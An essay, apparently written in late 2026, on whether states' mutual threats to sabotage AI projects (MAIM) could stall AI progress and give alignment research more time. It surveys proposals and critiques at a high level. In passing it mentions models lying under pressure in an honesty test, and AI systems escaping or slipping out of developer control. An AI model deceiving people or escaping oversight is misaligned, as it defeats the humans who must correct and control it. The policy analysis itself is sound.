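# Mutual threats of sabotage as a limit on AI progress, and the time they could give alignment research

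## Why the pace of AI development matters for alignment and for rival states

Superintelligence usually means AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. No one has built it, but companies in the United States and China are working towards it. Some strategists doubt that rival states would let one another finish. They argue that states can keep each other from completing it by credibly threatening to disable each other's most advanced AI projects. AI would then stall at a ceiling, a level of capability that no project passes because its owner expects rivals to disable it. The best-known version of the idea is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed it in 2025 as part of a national security strategy.

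If mutual threats of sabotage stalled AI progress, the stall would, as a side effect, give more time to researchers who work on making AI safe. Many of them think they have too little.

### Alignment and the window for working on it

Alignment means getting AI systems to reliably do what their developers and users intend, including in cases no one can check. Most of the difficulty is in those cases. A developer can compare a model's answers with known facts and train away the wrong ones, but it is much harder to train a system to behave well where no person could tell good behaviour from bad.

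An experiment from early 2025 gives a small example of the problem. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* describes MASK, an honesty test that the center built with Scale AI. The researchers asked each model a neutral factual question to get its usual answer, then gave it a prompt that pressured it to state a falsehood. None of the 30 leading models they tested stayed honest in more than half of the cases. Developers have long since replaced those models, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems, but the results do show that accuracy can improve with model size without any improvement in honesty.

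Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at the AI company Anthropic who writes here in a personal capacity, argues that pace matters for alignment because safety work takes time. Developers build AI in stages, and at each stage they have to learn enough to be sure that the next systems they build will not destroy humanity. They fail if the next stage arrives before they have learned this. Carlsmith considers human alignment researchers "too scarce and slow", so he places much of his hope in AI systems that do alignment research themselves. Such systems could write and run experiments, search another model's output for signs of deception, and work as thousands of copies at once. He adds that even if AI does most or all of the alignment work, it still matters how much time it has, which makes ceilings and stalls in AI progress relevant in that case too.

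The alignment window is the period in which AI is capable enough to do useful alignment research but not yet capable of causing a catastrophe. During this period, researchers can get substantial help from AI and can survive and learn from its failures. A stall in AI progress before this period would leave the work to the few people who do it now, and a stall after it would come too late because AI could already cause a catastrophe.

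Neither edge of the window is sharp, and the evidence from late 2026 about the first is mixed. In November METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on coverage in MIT Technology Review, some skills kept improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that call for judgement than on coding. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing tests that would expose hidden faults is central to alignment research, so these results suggest that the window has opened for the parts of the work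 that a computer can check and hardly at all for the rest. Models also fell short on ordinary office work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research institute Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) offers one of the better-informed outside opinions on how near the dangerous edge is. The reviewers, who saw a private version of the company's report, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of mid-July 2026 was low. They also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Their judgement covers only one company and one kind of risk, but it puts the edge nearer than the weak results on judgement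 tasks might suggest.

There could be almost no window in which AI can do alignment research but is not yet dangerous. An AI system that can plan and carry out an alignment research project can probably do the same for a project to build stronger AI, which is one of the abilities that make AI dangerous.

### How AI research by AI could close the window

Most of the work of improving AI is cognitive, such as writing code, choosing experiments and interpreting the results. As AI gets better at this work, AI companies improve their models faster, and the better models speed up the next round of improvements. Intelligence recursion is the extreme case, in which a large population of AI systems does AI research fully autonomously and designs its own successors.

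Suppose, as an invented example, that the two edges of the window are two years apart at the 2024 pace of progress. At twice that pace the window lasts one year, and at ten times that pace it lasts about ten weeks.

AI systems that speed up capability research could also speed up alignment research. If both sped up equally, a faster pace would not reduce the amount of alignment work done before the danger arrives. There is some reason to doubt that they would. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can score the answer, but it works less well where success is vague or slow to show. Much of capability research can be scored by computer. Less of alignment research can, and it relies more on people's reading, argument and judgment, which would not get ten times faster.

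The fullest outside account of how much AI development has sped up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Between mid-August and the end of October, Anthropic gave METR's researchers access to internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and let them interview staff. The central finding, as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that scores on Anthropic's version of a broad capability index have grown since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause this. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes roughly 80% of the current speed-up to the use of AI but calls that share very uncertain.

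METR's estimate may be too high, because the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and progress in the comparison years may have been unusually slow. It may prove too low if AI takes over more of the research. METR thinks the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3. It gave little weight to informal staff polls in which users of the newest internal model put themselves at about 12 times their normal productivity. People answered the polls quickly, and a faster employee does not speed up a company by the same factor. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would halt progress in the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

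People were still directing the research. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish noted in a reply that METR had concluded AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training new models on its own (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Doubling the pace with humans in charge is still a long way from recursive self-improvement, though METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon play a larger part.

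Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, is far more sceptical of the trend. He compares forecasts based on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. Real work is messier, and the tasks that AI completes there are much shorter. From June to October 2026, the length of task that AI finishes four times out of five at OpenAI grew far more slowly than the well-known forecasts imply. Naam acknowledges that he uses little or no Anthropic data, because Anthropic has not released equally detailed figures. METR's evidence for a speed-up and Naam's evidence against the forecasts therefore come from different companies, and both could be right. The window could shrink slowly over years or close within months of a breakthrough in automated research.

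### Why states watch each other's projects

Governments also have reason to care about this race, mainly because it could give one state a decisive advantage, a lead so large that even nuclear-armed rivals could no longer resist it. No great power has clearly held such an advantage over another. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and still could not dictate terms to the Soviet Union. Superintelligence might give a state more power than that monopoly did, for example by finding every missile submarine at sea, disabling an enemy's command networks, or designing weapons and defences faster than anyone could copy them. These abilities are speculative, but a government could fear them without being certain they are possible.

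Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang base their proposal on two ways a rival's project could end, which the Center for AI Safety sets out in its summary. If the rival builds superintelligence and keeps control of it, it could undermine the security of every other state. If it loses control, the system could endanger all states, including the rival itself. Either fear gives a government a motive to stop the project, so even one that dismisses runaway AI as science fiction, or one that trusts its rival's intentions, can have a reason to act.

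The same fears make it hard for a government to slow its own companies. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to "pace" its progress, but wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian regimes allows. Zilan Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* starts from that passage. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer.

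The United States leads China in AI by a moderate margin, and the best models are improving quickly. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, against 6 points a year for models without that kind of training. Epoch AI reports that every model at the top of the index since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that by late November the best public American model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65 on the index of the ranking firm Artificial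 Analysis, and the best Chinese one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. The article adds that the lag might grow to nine months as the United States tightens its controls on chips and companies guard their models against copying. The true gap may be wider, since American companies often hold back their strongest models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months for this and notes that the top American labs have about 16 times the computing power of the Chinese ones. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, reports a performance gap of only about 3 percent in October, but a small difference in scores can correspond to a long delay if the scores bunch together near the top. Most of the estimates in months fall between six and nine, which is close enough for each side to imagine the other ahead.

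### Deterrence, prevention and striking back

Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to act by changing what he expects to happen if he does. A shop can deter theft by locking its watches in a glass case or by prosecuting every thief it catches. The locked case is deterrence by denial, which discourages an act by making it likely to fail. Prosecution is deterrence by punishment, which threatens separate harm in response to the act. Denial requires the means to make the act fail, while punishment requires the opponent to believe that the threat will be carried out even when doing so can no longer undo the act. A threat to wreck a rival's AI project works mainly by denial, because the rival would spend vast sums without getting a working system. A state could add punishment, such as trade sanctions or attacks on other targets.

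Strategists also distinguish two reasons for striking first. A pre-emptive attack responds to an attack thought to be imminent, while a preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. The standard example of pre-emption is Israel's attack on the Egyptian air force in June 1967, when Egyptian troops had massed near its border, although historians still argue over how imminent an Egyptian attack was. The American government called its 2003 invasion of Iraq "pre-emptive", but most scholars class that war as preventive, since Iraq was not about to attack. Many lawyers accept a strike against an imminent attack as self-defence, but far fewer accept a preventive one. A preventive attacker is also under pressure to act soon, because the rival becomes harder to stop with each month of waiting. Sabotage of an AI project would nearly always be preventive, since training a model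 does not mean that an attack is imminent.

Nuclear deterrence between the great powers rests on the threat of punishment. If two states have 1,000 warheads each and one destroys 95% of the other's arsenal in a surprise attack, the victim still has 50, enough to ruin the attacker's largest cities. A government that foresees this will not attack. Strategists call this arrangement mutual assured destruction (MAD), and they call the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack a second-strike capability. States protect that ability by hiding missiles in submarines and burying them in hardened silos. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to restrict their missile defences, partly so that neither would doubt the other's ability to retaliate. When weapons are few and easy to find, each side may fear losing its arsenal unless it fires first, and a crisis can turn into a war that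 neither wanted.

A decisive advantage in AI would remove this protection by leaving rival states unable to strike back. Any threat against a superintelligence project therefore has to take effect before the project succeeds. Governments would make such threats to guard their own position, not as a safety measure, and would act when a rival's progress frightened them. Nothing ensures that this would happen after AI has become useful for alignment research and before it has become dangerous, so it is unclear whether the threats could hold AI progress within that window.

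## The case for a standoff that buys time

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper about national security, starts from what governments fear in one another's AI projects, rather than from the need for time to do alignment research. A delay in AI progress follows from those fears. Deterrence is one of three parts of the strategy, along with keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors, and keeping the United States competitive, above all by securing its supply of AI chips.

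The case for a standoff is partly a response to a rival plan, an American crash programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. In the podcast *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks said that under this plan the United States would extend its lead, build superintelligence first and then tell every other country what to do. He thought China was already too close for Washington to count on a large lead. He also thought no state could hide such a project, because satellites would spot a trillion-dollar data centre in the desert and rivals would notice if several hundred leading researchers disappeared.

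### Why a rival could tolerate neither outcome

The argument depends heavily on the intelligence recursion, since a lead of a few months in ordinary progress would not put one superpower beyond another's reach. Hendrycks illustrated the process in the podcast with round numbers. OpenAI had perhaps 200 researchers, but once an AI system could do AI research very well, a company could run 100,000 copies of it around the clock, each working at 100 times human speed. A state that began such a process might have superintelligence a year later. In practice the copies would compete for the same chips, so research would not speed up in proportion to their number, but the argument requires only a jump large enough to leave rivals no time to catch up.

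Such a jump would increase both fears behind the proposal. Hendrycks says Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, whom he calls the three most cited AI researchers, think a developer could lose control of the process. A state that kept control could use the system to develop weapons, such as a missile defence good enough to weaken a rival's second strike.

In September 2025, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a colleague at the Center for AI Safety, argued in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that promises would not calm these fears. For example, they say an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia. They expect even a state's allies to object to a recursion, because a loss of control would threaten them too.

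Solving alignment would not by itself end the standoff. An aligned superintelligence would do what its owner wanted, which is what a rival fears if the project succeeds. Better alignment methods could make one government more willing to go ahead and the others more anxious to stop it, unless the governments had also settled who would control the system.

This argument assumes that superintelligence would be as powerful as the authors think. The forecaster Peter Wildeford lists that claim first when he summarises the argument in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Hendrycks defends the claim by arguing that anyone who denies it has to bet that few destabilising technological breakthroughs are still to come, and he doubts that governments would accept that bet.

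Other dangerous abilities might not provoke sabotage. An AI expert in virology could help terrorists make a biological weapon, but Hendrycks thinks this gives superpowers a reason to cooperate, since an epidemic would threaten them both. He expects threats of sabotage to centre on abilities that upset the balance of power, such as tracking mobile missile launchers. The limit on AI progress would therefore depend on what frightened rival governments, and some dangers to the public could grow while AI was still well below that limit.

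### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a series of increasingly hostile acts that a state could use against a rival's AI project. They call an attack on such a project a "maiming attack". The mildest act is espionage, through which intelligence agencies learn what the rival is building and how far it has got. The next is covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers quietly degrade the training process so that the finished model performs poorly. If that fails, a state can openly launch a cyberattack on a data centre or the services it depends on. A further step is physical strikes on data centres, which Hendrycks and his co-authors think would probably be unnecessary. In the worst case, a state could turn to broader hostilities, including threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI.

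A ladder of this kind lets a state answer a small provocation with a small act and keep harsher ones in reserve. The rival can see the objections mounting and has several chances to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja see early escalations as messages that would show a rival it had crossed a line even if all other communication had failed.

The authors deny that they are advocating attacks. They present the ladder as a forecast of what frightened states would do, then advise on how to keep the result from turning into war. The forecast and the advice are hard to separate in places, because some of the advice concerns the means of sabotage. They want states to get better at disabling AI projects by cyberattack because they think a government with that option has less need of missiles.

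### Why they think protection is impractical

If a state could easily shield its project, threats of sabotage would do little to deter it. The authors argue that no current defence would save a data centre above ground from hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre on the way. A state that wanted to protect its data centre would have to build it underground. They estimate that this would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction, so a data centre that took two years to build on the surface would take six to ten. They also estimate that it would bring the total cost to hundreds of billions of dollars, and the extra money would come out of the budget for AI chips.

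Engineers would have to cool the world's largest supercomputer inside a bunker, and the authors consider it infeasible to refit such a site when newer chips arrive. Rivals could sabotage the work during the long construction, or threaten something else the builder values. Burying the machines would not keep out hackers or disloyal employees. No one has yet buried a data centre on this scale, so the figures for time and cost are untested estimates.

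Hendrycks and Khoja point to other weak spots. The largest data centres give off so much heat that they are hard to hide or bury. Security at most AI companies is lax, and the supply chains for the best chips are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years. A company could reduce these weaknesses, but doing so would take time and slow its research.

In the interview with Frazier and colleagues, Hendrycks also argued against trying to secure American companies against a superpower's spies. He said this would take many years, and the companies would have to vet their whole workforce and lose many of their best people. He thought the result would also be less stable, because rivals who could no longer see what a project was doing might assume the worst. He preferred that the United States get better at watching projects abroad.

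### A default that postpones superintelligence

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think sabotaging an AI project is much easier than protecting one, so they conclude that any state bidding for superintelligence must expect its rivals to disable the project before it is finished. They call this standoff the default. It requires governments to understand their situation, but it doesn't require a treaty. They write that the result may be a stalemate that "postpones the emergence of superintelligence". They also expect it to limit many of the ways people could lose control of AI and to frustrate attempts to monopolize power.

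Supporters of such a standoff expect it to help safety because states would forbid recursion, in which AI systems improve AI with very little human oversight. If fear of sabotage kept every state from starting such a project, nobody would rush through that stage. The threats would do less about slower dangers, such as a flawed model that a company deploys widely without alarming any foreign government.

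The "default" is a prediction about how governments will reason once they are worried enough, not a description of 2025. Hendrycks said in March of that year that he was describing where the world might be later, and that Beijing was not then talking in these terms. He expected more officials to take the prospect of superintelligence seriously as AI improved, and thought they would then reach his conclusion.

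The stall would also not cover all of AI. Hendrycks assumes that companies will keep competing as fast as they can and will not halt voluntarily. He thinks that if states ruled out a race to superintelligence, the competition would move into other fields, such as robotics, chip-making and drones. Companies would keep selling AI services and could keep improving them up to the ceiling. This matters to alignment researchers because a stall that left the existing models running would also leave them available for research.

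### Keeping the standoff stable

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the standoff is the default but will not last without deliberate effort. It cites the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences and so stayed vulnerable to each other. It proposes a similar understanding for AI, under which states would agree not to harden their data centres. Even a rumour of fortification could alarm a rival, and some critics think that hardening could itself set off an attack. The treaty lasted 30 years, until the United States withdrew in 2002.

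A shared understanding of the escalation ladder would also help. Each government should know beforehand what the others are prepared to do, and in response to what, so that none mistakes a cyberattack meant to stop a training run for the start of a war. *Superintelligence Strategy* adds that states should keep large stocks of AI chips away from rogue regimes and extremists, who might not respond to threats as a cautious government would.

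*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes building large data centres in remote places. If a data centre shares a power plant with a city, an attack on its electricity supply also cuts off power to the city's residents. Hendrycks compares the proposal with "city avoidance", the Cold War idea of aiming nuclear weapons at military bases instead of cities.

Inspections would address a different risk, that a state disables a harmless project by mistake. From outside, a data centre that serves millions of ordinary users may be hard to tell apart from one that is designing a successor AI. The threat of sabotage would give governments leverage to demand inspections and companies a reason to allow them. The authors suggest that AI systems could protect trade secrets by inspecting on site and reporting only whether the project complied, though they admit this is speculative. They also suggest joint off-switches,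 which would let states shut down a project by agreement instead of attacking it.

### How the authors expect it to end

The paper does not present MAIM as something that would last for decades. Its authors hope that, while the threats hold, states will grow richer from the AI they already have and see more to gain from trading with one another. In that calmer period, several states would jointly supervise a slow intelligence recursion, with a low tolerance for risk and an agreement on how to share the benefits. In the podcast, Hendrycks similarly expected states to forestall a recursion unless it took place on shared terms, and he put a jointly agreed one "much later on".

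The supervised recursion would use the same technical process that the threats had held back. Joint control would remove the fear that one state would dominate the rest, and a slower pace would leave more time to catch a fault before the next generation of AI inherited it. Before this could begin, governments that had spent years threatening one another's data centres would have to agree on how much risk to accept and how to divide the gains.

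### The restatement of September 2025

Several analysts had criticised Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), often by showing that it lacked some feature of nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that the comparison was mainly a teaching aid. A state that relies on retaliation has to survive an attack and know who launched it. Under MAIM, a state disables a rival's AI project as soon as the project looks like an imminent threat, so it needs no second-strike capability. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

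Hendrycks and Khoja call this sabotage "preemption". The original paper's term, "preventive sabotage", fits strategists' usual vocabulary better. The newer word reflects their argument that a bid for dominance through superintelligence can itself count as an act of war, so a state that sabotages the bid is defending itself. They concede that few people see it that way yet, and they expect norms to shift as officials grasp the stakes. Until then, a government would probably see sabotage of its data centre as an unprovoked attack.

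They also argue that the threat works even if no one can prove who carried out an act of sabotage. A government that expects somebody to wreck its project has reason to hold back, whichever rival it turns out to be. This seems right, though the project's owner must at least suspect sabotage. A company that blames a disappointing model on bad luck will train another. Hidden sabotage can therefore delay a project without deterring anyone, unless governments already expect it.

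The essay also sets a modest standard of success. Nuclear deterrence has had to work for most of a century, but by the essay's account MAIM needs to hold off superintelligence only "for some years", until states can move to an arrangement they can verify. The essay argues that the threats would help bring this about. Wary rivals are unlikely to accept a voluntary halt unless they can detect and stop violations, and a state that can already spy on and disable foreign projects has part of what it needs. Inspections could then gradually replace espionage.

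Hendrycks and Khoja draw their red line at the recursion itself, which they expect to take months or years to produce superintelligence, long enough for a rival to intervene. Critics doubt that the line is clear enough, or the threat severe enough, to deter a determined state. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the policy would be useful even if a state raced on regardless. That state would have to spend heavily on hardening, which would leave less for research, and it might choose less provocative methods than a recursion. On this view, a threat that fails to deter can still slow a project down. Other states would also remain free to "consider sober next steps", meaning further escalation.

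### A scenario from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, who worry far more about extinction than about the balance of power, have considered a similar standoff. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants the world to stop developing frontier AI until it can do so safely. Their paper *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. In one, "Threat of Sabotage", countries threaten to interfere with one another's projects, which keeps all of their AI at a low level and stalls progress without international cooperation. Barnett and Scher treat MAIM as a version of this scenario and say it may be a default, though they are unsure how likely or how stable it is.

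In their account, a ceiling is stable only if a country can detect and stop a dangerous project within its rival's "breakout time", the time the rival would need to advance secretly beyond the permitted level. Suppose a country needs four months to discover a hidden project and two more to disable it. If the rival needed a year to break out, the threat would work. If better methods cut the breakout time to three months, the rival would finish before the country discovered the project.

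States could improve their chances of stopping a rival by watching more closely, getting better at sabotage or slowing breakout. For closer watching, Barnett and Scher cite the Treaty on Open Skies, which let its members fly reconnaissance aircraft over one another's territory. To slow breakout, they suggest countries could dismantle data centres and chip factories, much as the naval powers agreed in 1922 to scrap warships.

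The right level of security would be hard to set. Companies would need defences strong enough to keep terrorists and criminals from stealing a model, but weak enough for foreign governments to spy on the project and disable it if necessary. Both conditions may hold while the most advanced training requires many thousands of chips in one place. Barnett and Scher warn that this could change, and that each side might gradually close off the routes the other had used for sabotage.

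The researchers also rate each scenario on four kinds of risk, using their own judgement. Besides the threats of sabotage, they consider a world much like the present one with little regulation ("Light-Touch"), an American government race for dominance ("US National Project"), and an international agreement to build the ability to stop AI development, followed by a halt ("Off Switch and Halt"). One of the four risks is "lock-in", in which bad conditions, such as a global authoritarian regime, become permanent.

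| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Barnett and Scher agree with Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that threats of sabotage could slow AI development and make a loss of control less likely. They rate the risk of war in such a standoff as high as in an outright American race. They also point out that even if the United States and China could somehow promise not to seek a decisive advantage over each other, both might still rush to superintelligence for economic reasons and build it misaligned.

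For these reasons they treat the standoff as a possible step towards an agreed halt. They think a halt might have to last decades before anyone could be confident of resuming safely, much longer than the "some years" for which Hendrycks and Khoja want the threats to hold.

### From delay to AI-run alignment research

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang claim that the standoff would delay superintelligence. They do not make the further claim that researchers could use the delay to get AI systems to solve alignment. They expect AI to do research on safeguards, but they place that work in the eventual recursion, when AI systems would be improving too quickly for human researchers to keep up.

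The paper *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that deterrence would delay very advanced AI and so give more time to solve key technical problems. It predicts that such a regime would be temporary, because hardware and algorithms would probably keep improving while it lasted. It also suggests that deterrence could make alignment harder. A state in a standoff would want AI systems that strongly favour it and help police its rivals, and these might be more inclined to seek power than systems built for other purposes.

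*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes a treaty rather than a standoff, considers the objection that a short pause might be enough if AI could automate alignment research. It grants that this might work if the companies had a detailed plan, which they have not published, and acted with much more caution than they do today. The AI systems doing the research would have to be aligned already, or people would need a way to get useful work out of misaligned ones. Barnett and Scher also ask what research a project should give to AI once AI can automate safety work, but they ask it about the American national project, not a standoff. Carlsmith's argument that AI researchers need time too applies to a stall whatever its cause.

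Nobody appears to have published the full argument that mutual threats of sabotage would stall AI progress and that AI could do alignment research during the stall. The argument is coherent if progress stalls at a high enough level of capability. In the version Hendrycks described, companies keep their models and continue to use them, so alignment researchers could run many copies of the best systems available when progress stopped.

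The MIRI version of the standoff might not let researchers hand alignment work over to AI. If AI systems could automate AI research, a country that kept them could break out of the stall very quickly, even with limited computing power. Barnett and Scher conclude that countries might have to delete such systems and go back to weaker ones, and that verifying that a rival had done so would be difficult. The deleted systems would include those best able to do alignment research, leaving researchers with AI that could help with parts of the work but not take it over.

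## The case that the threats would not hold anyone back

A ceiling would form only if the leading state believed that its rivals would notice a dangerous project in time, dare to attack it and manage to disable it. Critics of MAIM think a leader could reasonably doubt each part of this. AI improves in small steps, so no single advance may ever look worth a war. The most important work happens inside companies, where foreign governments see little of it. An attack might delay a project by several months, but the company would then start again behind better defences, and the attacker would have to worry about how a nuclear power would respond. A leader who expects all this keeps building. Rival states can make the same calculation, so they put their effort into catching up or stealing the leader's models, and AI progress does not stall.

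Critics argue that sabotage might be common and still not persuade anyone to give up. Their argument does not require anyone to be reckless. A government could dread superintelligence in a rival's hands and still prefer, at every point, to continue.

### Seven features of nuclear deterrence

Wildeford and his co-author, Oscar Delaney, begin with the comparison to nuclear weapons. They list seven features that make retaliation for a nuclear attack almost certain, and so deter one, then ask whether AI shares them. Some of their points build on a RAND Corporation commentary by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*.

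| Feature of nuclear deterrence | Does AI have it? | Wildeford and Delaney's reason |
|---|---|---|
| An attack crosses a clear red line | No | AI improves gradually, and no step resembles a missile launch |
| Everyone can see an attack coming | No | Developers could hide a project, and outsiders could misjudge what its AI can do |
| The victim knows who attacked | No | AI could imitate another country's coding style and communications |
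| The means to retaliate survive a first strike | Unclear | Nobody knows whether future AI attacks could break through defences |
| Retaliation almost always succeeds | Unclear | The owner could rebuild a data centre or move the training elsewhere |
| Owners rarely lose control of the weapons | Unclear | An AI system might act on its own and escape |
| Both sides understand all of this | No | Governments do not yet act on MAIM's principles |

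By this count, AI lacks four of the seven features and may lack the other three. The count makes MAIM look worse than it is, because identifying the attacker and surviving a first strike matter mainly for retaliation, and MAIM does not depend on retaliation. The danger that a developer will lose control of its AI hardly weakens the threat, since it gives rivals another reason to intervene. Governments can also come to understand the situation better. Hendrycks and Khoja note that intelligence agencies and cyber commands already have the job of spying on foreign AI and preparing attacks on it, and that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930.

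The other gaps are harder to dismiss. To stop a rival's project, a state has to know what it objects to, detect it and have a way to end it.

### Seven conditions for any deterrent

David Abecassis offers a fairer test in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). He lists seven conditions that apply to any kind of deterrence, drawn partly from the work of Michael Mazarr, one of the RAND authors. Abecassis judges that the threats in MAIM meet few of them.

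1. No one can take the unwanted step without crossing the red line, an act that a state has said, or shown, it will answer with force or sabotage. Hendrycks has proposed fully automated AI research as the line. Abecassis thinks this is as late as anyone could react, because AI that writes software by itself may be only a short step from AI that disables a nuclear arsenal.
2. The state making the threat can monitor the line. Developers often cannot predict how well their own next model will perform at a given task, and a finished model can gain abilities when people give it better tools. A foreign government has to make the same judgement from far away.
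3. The state can communicate the line clearly. Hendrycks and his co-authors name some critical capabilities, such as highly sophisticated cyberattack, but do not define a threshold. Models tend to improve at many things at once, so a line broad enough to catch the dangerous abilities would catch a good deal of harmless progress too.
4. The state is able to carry out the threat. Abecassis expects sabotage to slow a project rather than stop it.
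5. The state is willing to carry out the threat. Open strikes bring diplomatic damage and a risk of war, so a rival may doubt that they would come. Starting at the bottom of the escalation ladder could help a state prove its resolve.
6. The threat outweighs the gain. MAIM's supporters describe the prize as lasting dominance and the price of losing as subjugation. A delay looks small beside either.
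7. The other side weighs costs and benefits at all. It need not be perfectly rational, and here Abecassis sees something in MAIM's favour, since cautious leaders may shrink from a project that is likely to end in a ruined investment. But fear or ambition could also make them gamble, and a government may let private companies race on because it is afraid to spoil its chance of winning.

The second and third conditions look too strict. Abecassis illustrates his scheme with American deterrence of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, in which the United States deliberately keeps its response vague. He thinks MAIM's main defect is that it lacks effective red lines that outsiders can monitor, and he would draw the line much earlier, at chip-making or the large data centres that advanced AI needs. He still thinks Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang identified the right problem, that states will not stand by while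 a rival builds superintelligence.

### No clear line to defend

A state that wants to cross a line without provoking a response can move towards it in steps too small to justify one, a tactic strategists call salami slicing. Wildeford and Delaney ask at what point China would object if the United States moved gradually towards superintelligence, and they find no obvious answer. Computing power can also grow gradually. Epoch AI calculates that the record for the most computing power at a single AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 10% a month. A government that meant to object eventually would have to decide each month whether another 10% increase justified a confrontation.

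Hendrycks and Khoja reply that they have named a line, the recursion, which they distinguish from the AI-assisted research that companies do today. They also argue that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. No rival has tested how destructive an attack would have to be, and the American power grid has not gone down. Laws also constrain people even though judges have to apply words like "reasonable" that legislators deliberately leave undefined. Hendrycks and Khoja do accept that a threshold as vague as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches human abilities across the board) would deter no one.

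Their point about precision is sound, but their example is a poor match for AI research. A national blackout happens on a particular day and everyone notices, whereas automation happens gradually. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI research could speed up substantially before it was fully automated. A state could therefore get much of the benefit without crossing the line. Delaney gives a closer parallel in a later analysis. It is unclear what a Russian jet or drone would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, and he thinks Russia would be bolder if it knew that nothing would happen. Vague threats of this sort limit the incursions but do not end them.

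Abecassis notes that some people expect a recursion to run too fast for anyone to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja expect it to take months or years, but no one has ever observed one. They add that inspections could support an earlier line if a line at recursion proved too late, which assumes the inspections are already in place.

### Inspections that depend on threats

Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis finds this circular. A state that threatens to attack any project that crosses a line must be able to tell when one has crossed it. If it needs inspections to tell, its threat is not credible enough to secure them. The only way out he sees is to threaten targets with no clear link to dangerous AI, such as ordinary data centres or assets outside the AI industry. That would amount to blackmail, and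 he knows of no precedent for it. The threatened state would have reason to resist, and its rival could not put much trust in information given under duress.

Hendrycks and Khoja write that espionage comes first and inspections follow. They mention ways to check where AI chips are and AI-assisted inspections of data centres, but argue that no government will hurry to adopt such measures without strong pressure.

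This breaks the circle wherever spying is good enough to support a first demand, and the Cold War offers some encouragement. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their missiles in 1972, 15 years before they agreed to extensive inspections on each other's soil. Each relied on its own satellites, which could count the other's missile silos. Similarly, a government that sees an enormous new data centre can demand to know what it is for, even if it has no idea what runs there. But it could not make a specific demand about a change in how a company does its research, because it would probably not know that anything had changed.

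### Delay without denial

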